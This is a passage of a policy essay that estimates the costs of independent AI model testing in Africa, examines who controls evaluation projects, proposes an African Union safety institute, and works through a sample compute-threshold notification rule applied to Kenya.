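The cheapest method is to send a closed model questions through its ordinary interface, leaving the developer's chips to do the work. In February 2025, government AI safety institutes from several countries jointly tested two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. Suppose a Kenyan team sent 6,000 prompts five times each, every exchange used 1,000 tokens, and the developer charged $10 per million tokens:

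6,000 × 5 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $10 = $300

Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, might use a hundred times as many tokens as the simple test and cost $30,000. In the simple test, human reviewers would cost more than computing. If two reviewers each spent three minutes on one answer to every prompt, they would work 600 hours in total, which would cost $6,000 at $10 an hour. Marking with another AI model is cheaper but unreliable. In a joint exercise on agents in July 2025, automated marking differed from human reviewers' marking in 15% to 41% of cases, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

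Testing a model through its interface shows only its inputs and outputs, and the developer could close the tester's account. A law could require developers to sell the regulator access at the normal price and forbid them from cutting it off because of unwelcome results.

Running an open-weight model locally gives the regulator more freedom. It can examine the parameters, repeat a test as often as it likes and find out how easily further training removes the model's refusals. A small model needs only a gaming computer. For DeepSeek's V3, the regulator could rent two servers with eight H100s each, which would cost about this much for a month at $2 per chip per hour:

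16 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $23,040

Buying and installing 16 chips would cost nearly $1 million at Cassava's estimated $60,000 each. Renting makes more sense for an agency that tests a few models a year.

Inspecting a training run requires little compute but extensive access. Inspectors would read logs, question engineers and perhaps visit the data centre. Five specialists on $200,000 a year would cost $250,000 for three months, before travel. Repeating the run to check it would cost at least $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 and far more for a frontier model. Kenya has no legal power to enter a data centre in Texas, whatever its budget. The Oxford study of chip locations identified this limit.

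Some checks need only a calculator. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. Adan and colleagues report that InkubaLM, the South African language model, has 0.4 billion parameters and that its main dataset contains 2.4 billion tokens. If training went through the data once:

6 × 0.4 × 10⁹ × 2.4 × 10⁹ = 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about 1/17,000 of the EU's lower threshold. An official could check a frontier developer's compute figure the same way if the law required the developer to disclose both numbers.

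### Who controls the tests

A November 2026 paper by Adan and colleagues suggests that money for chips is not the main obstacle to independent testing in Africa. It examines twelve evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 using a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the compute, data, funding and access to models. Access concerns the terms on which evaluators get these resources. Adequacy concerns whether a test is rigorous and suits local conditions, and independence concerns whether evaluators can publish and repeat it without anyone's permission.

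In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, while Africans supplied data, labour or some of the tasks. In five, Africans designed the work but did not control the infrastructure for running tests. Africans designed the work and controlled at least part of the infrastructure in only three projects, two of which had what Adan and colleagues call high independence. One was a Ugandan speech recognition study by Sunbird AI, which used about 20 hours of grant-funded GPU time. The other was a South African university project on the sentiment of tweets, which used the universities' own computers and some paid cloud services.

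Design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The sample is also small and comes from public documents. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound is a more telling case. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but all the analysis took place in Spain, even though it ran on a single consumer graphics card that any of those countries could have afforded.

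In the international safety tests, Kenya's staff marked and analysed Kiswahili answers in February 2025, and in July they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform. The published records list no tests run by Kenya or Canada in either exercise, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Both countries may have agreed to specialise. If Kenya did want to run the tests, the cost of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to have stopped it. An agreement that let each participant run its own tasks and reuse the tools afterwards would probably help more than extra chips.

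The research access programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic give free credits for a single project, and researchers must apply again for the next. A regulator that relies on these credits therefore has a reason to avoid offending the company it is testing. At the prices above, the regulator should pay for access instead.

### Pooling through the African Union

Segun and colleagues propose sharing this work through an African AI safety institute. They report some activity on AI safety in 11 of 41 African countries (26.8%). Their data cover November 2021 to November 2023, before much of Africa's recent policy work. The count includes activity by non-state groups, so the share of governments active on AI safety may have been lower. Kenya alone showed evidence of official frameworks, government action and non-state work.

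The institute would test African models, study risks in the region and seek enough compute to evaluate frontier models. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country had such a body. Adan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, now treat Kenya's AI Safety Institute as one, with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computers of its own. A continental institute could build on it.

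Twenty staff at $50,000 a year would cost $1 million annually, or about $18,000 for each of the African Union's 55 members if they shared the cost. The institute might not have to buy chips, because governments could ask for time on Cassava's GPUs when they negotiate tax breaks or buy cloud services. Cassava has no documented programme that gives researchers access, but 1% of the GPUs at its Cape Town site would be 20, more than the 16 needed to run DeepSeek's V3.

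Segun and colleagues also want a permanent African Union forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years, to draft model rules and negotiate with technology companies for all members. If Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya accepted a single filing, it would take a developer little more work than filing in Kenya alone, while refusing to file would put the developer in breach in countries with about 26 million AI users in total. This would increase the countries' bargaining power, though it would still be small compared with the EU's.

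A binding African Union treaty would probably take years. Three or four willing countries could agree on a common form much sooner and let others join. They would also have to share control of the testing. If one country's institute ran every test while the others translated prompts, Africa would have the same division of labour internally that Adan and colleagues criticise abroad.

### A notification rule applied to two companies

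A country could put several of these instruments into a short rule:

1. A provider must notify the regulator before it offers a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in the country. Publishing the model for download counts as offering it.
2. The notice must name a local contact, state the training compute and include any safety report that the provider has published or filed abroad.
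3. The provider must report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning that it affects local users or of reporting it to a foreign authority.
4. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than one-third of the threshold.
5. If a provider does not comply, the regulator may publish its name and forbid public bodies to buy products that use its model.

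Suppose Kenya adopted this rule, and an American developer with no Kenyan office sold access there to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would name a Nairobi law firm as its contact, state how much computing power it used for training and attach its Californian transparency report. It would not have to run new tests. A Kenyan official might need two days to read the report. If the report did not mention Kiswahili, the regulator could run the 6,000-prompt test itself for about $6,300, including the cost of reviewers. If the developer later found criminals using its model to defraud thousands of mobile-money customers in Kenya, it would have three days to tell the regulator, which could warn the banks.

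The developer could still refuse to file. Kenya would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there, which is why the rule relies on publicity and public purchasing. A developer could ignore both if it sells nothing to the Kenyan government and its customers don't care whether it files. Kenya's remaining option would be to block the service, which would seriously harm everyone who uses it.

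Now take a Nairobi start-up that adapts an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to give farming advice. It rents one server with eight H100s for three days, at a cost of about $1,150. At 40% of full speed, the server performs:

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 259,200 seconds = 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

One-third of the threshold is about 4,000 times as much computation, which would take the server 33 years, so the start-up files nothing.

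The start-up could still lose county governments as customers if it built its tool on a much larger open-weight model whose developer had ignored the rule. The rule should therefore let the start-up file the developer's published documents itself. Because the threshold exempts small models, regulators would not be notified of one whose refusals had been weakened by fine-tuning. Kenya would have to rely on deployer duties and consumer law to catch a farming tool that gave dangerous advice on pesticides.
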